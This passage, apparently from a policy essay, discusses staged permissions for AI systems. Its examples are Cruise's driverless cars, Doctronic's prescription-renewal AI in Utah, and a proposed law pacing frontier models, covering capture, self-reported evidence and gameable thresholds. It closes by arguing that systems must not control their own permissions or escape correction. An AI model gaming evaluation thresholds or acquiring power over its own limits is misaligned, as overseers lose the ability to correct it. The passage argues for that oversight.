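According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry shaping regulation to suit itself. A large AI company can afford assessments and evaluators that a new competitor could not, so a rule that imposes these costs on both may protect the larger one. The endorsements of the September proposal came from the heads of other large companies, so they do not weaken this objection.

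Supporters of the plan can reply that it targets frontier laboratories, which are already rich. It would affect a start-up only if the start-up trained a comparably strong model, which would be just as dangerous. This is a good reply if the law defines its threshold by capability, but not if companies help to set the threshold low enough to catch their smaller rivals. Amodei's company, Anthropic, would also have to wait, and whether it would benefit is a separate question from whether the rule would make people safer.

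Capture can also make rules too weak. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the EU AI Act gives providers a lot of discretion and lets industry help write the standards, which could weaken the limits on AI agents. Under a law on pacing, industry could have the same influence over what officials count as a "much stronger" model.

### Evidence that comes from the company

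In every scheme described here, the company produces most of the evidence about its own system, which is risky, as Cruise's video shows. Doctronic writes the monthly reports that Utah relies on. Its application cited a study of 500 urgent-care cases in which its AI's treatment plans matched the clinicians' 99.2% of the time. Doctronic's chief executive co-wrote that study, which tested the AI on diagnosing new complaints rather than renewing prescriptions.

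Regulators can reduce this dependence by punishing concealment and finding other sources of information. California did both with Cruise, although it was lucky that another agency knew about the second movement. The state's current rules require each car to preserve sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. Such a rule would have helped explain why the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, but would not have guaranteed a record of the car dragging her afterwards.

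Outside evaluators are a better remedy where a regulator can get them. Utah's October pilots include some, according to the title of Stevens (2026), *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Evaluators need access to raw records, and someone other than the company should choose and pay them. An agent can do a great deal between monthly reports, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that occasional checks do not equip a regulator to oversee agents or intervene in what they do.

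### Permissions that become hard to withdraw

Companies and the public can come to treat a permission as a right. Once a company has bought a fleet and people rely on it to get to work, a regulator who takes the cars off the road will face complaints from both. California may make this worse because its widest permit, for deployment, lasts indefinitely unless the DMV acts, whereas companies must renew a testing permit every two years.

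Regulators do withdraw permits, as they did with Cruise after a horrifying accident and a misleading presentation, but a slow rise in minor collisions is harder to act on. California's newer power to impose partial restrictions should help, because officials can take 50 cars off the road or keep the fleet out of one district without ending the service.

Expiry dates help more because the company has to make its case again. Utah's agreement would end automatically if nobody extended it. This could disrupt patients' care if officials are merely slow, so a regulator could have the system return to its previous stage when an extension is late. For Doctronic, that would mean a doctor looking at every prescription renewal again.

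### Thresholds that companies can game

A company that needs 50,000 miles could drive them all on quiet, sunny roads, so California requires the miles to cover all the conditions in which the cars will operate. Doctronic could raise its rate of agreement with doctors by having the AI decide only easy cases, which would be safe but would show little about how well the AI decides for itself. Regulators can detect this because the reports must also count the requests that the AI refused and the cases that doctors reviewed.

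A company can also get round a threshold by taking small steps. Under California's rules, a company needs a new approval to raise its cars' top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. It can't avoid this by making several increases of 10, because the rule measures each one from the speed on the approved permit. A law on pacing would need similar protection. If a wait applied only to models much stronger than their immediate predecessor, a company could train a series of slightly stronger ones and never have to wait. The law should compare each new model with the last one that evaluators examined.

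Officials can also keep some discretion, as Utah does by setting no pass mark. Companies then can't aim for a set score, but they also can't predict the decision, and officials under pressure may find it easier to lower a standard they never wrote down. Publishing a minimum, with discretion to ask for more, avoids the worst of these problems and still discourages companies from aiming only for that minimum.

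### Whether the ladder has a top

If good evidence always justifies another step, the delegation view seems to lead to AI systems that decide everything. AI leaders argued about this in November 2026. According to Axios' *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, some Anthropic employees think that humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Axios also cited past remarks by Amodei about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Without naming Anthropic, Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said that people should stay in charge.

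Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, as Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that completes a task, such as driving a car, from one that governs society. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction fits the schemes in California and Utah. A driverless car makes life-critical decisions every minute, but even at the stage with the broadest permission, its operator can immobilise it and the DMV can take it off the road. The AI that renews prescriptions decides what an individual patient receives, but only from a list of medicines that people choose. Both systems have a lot of autonomy, but within limits that people set and the systems cannot extend.

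That suggests the stages should end before a system controls its own permissions. A record of good decisions can justify letting the system make more of them, because people can withdraw the permission if the record turns out to be misleading. The record cannot justify giving up that power, since people would then have no way to correct the mistake. It might one day be reasonable to give the invoice agent a limit of €50,000, but the agent should never decide whether the finance manager can lower it.

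Keeping the power to grant permission with human officials is harder in practice than in principle. A regulator with too few staff might use AI to review safety cases, and then come to approve whatever it recommends. Officials would still have formal authority and sign every permit, but they would have lost most of their real authority without anyone having decided to hand it over.
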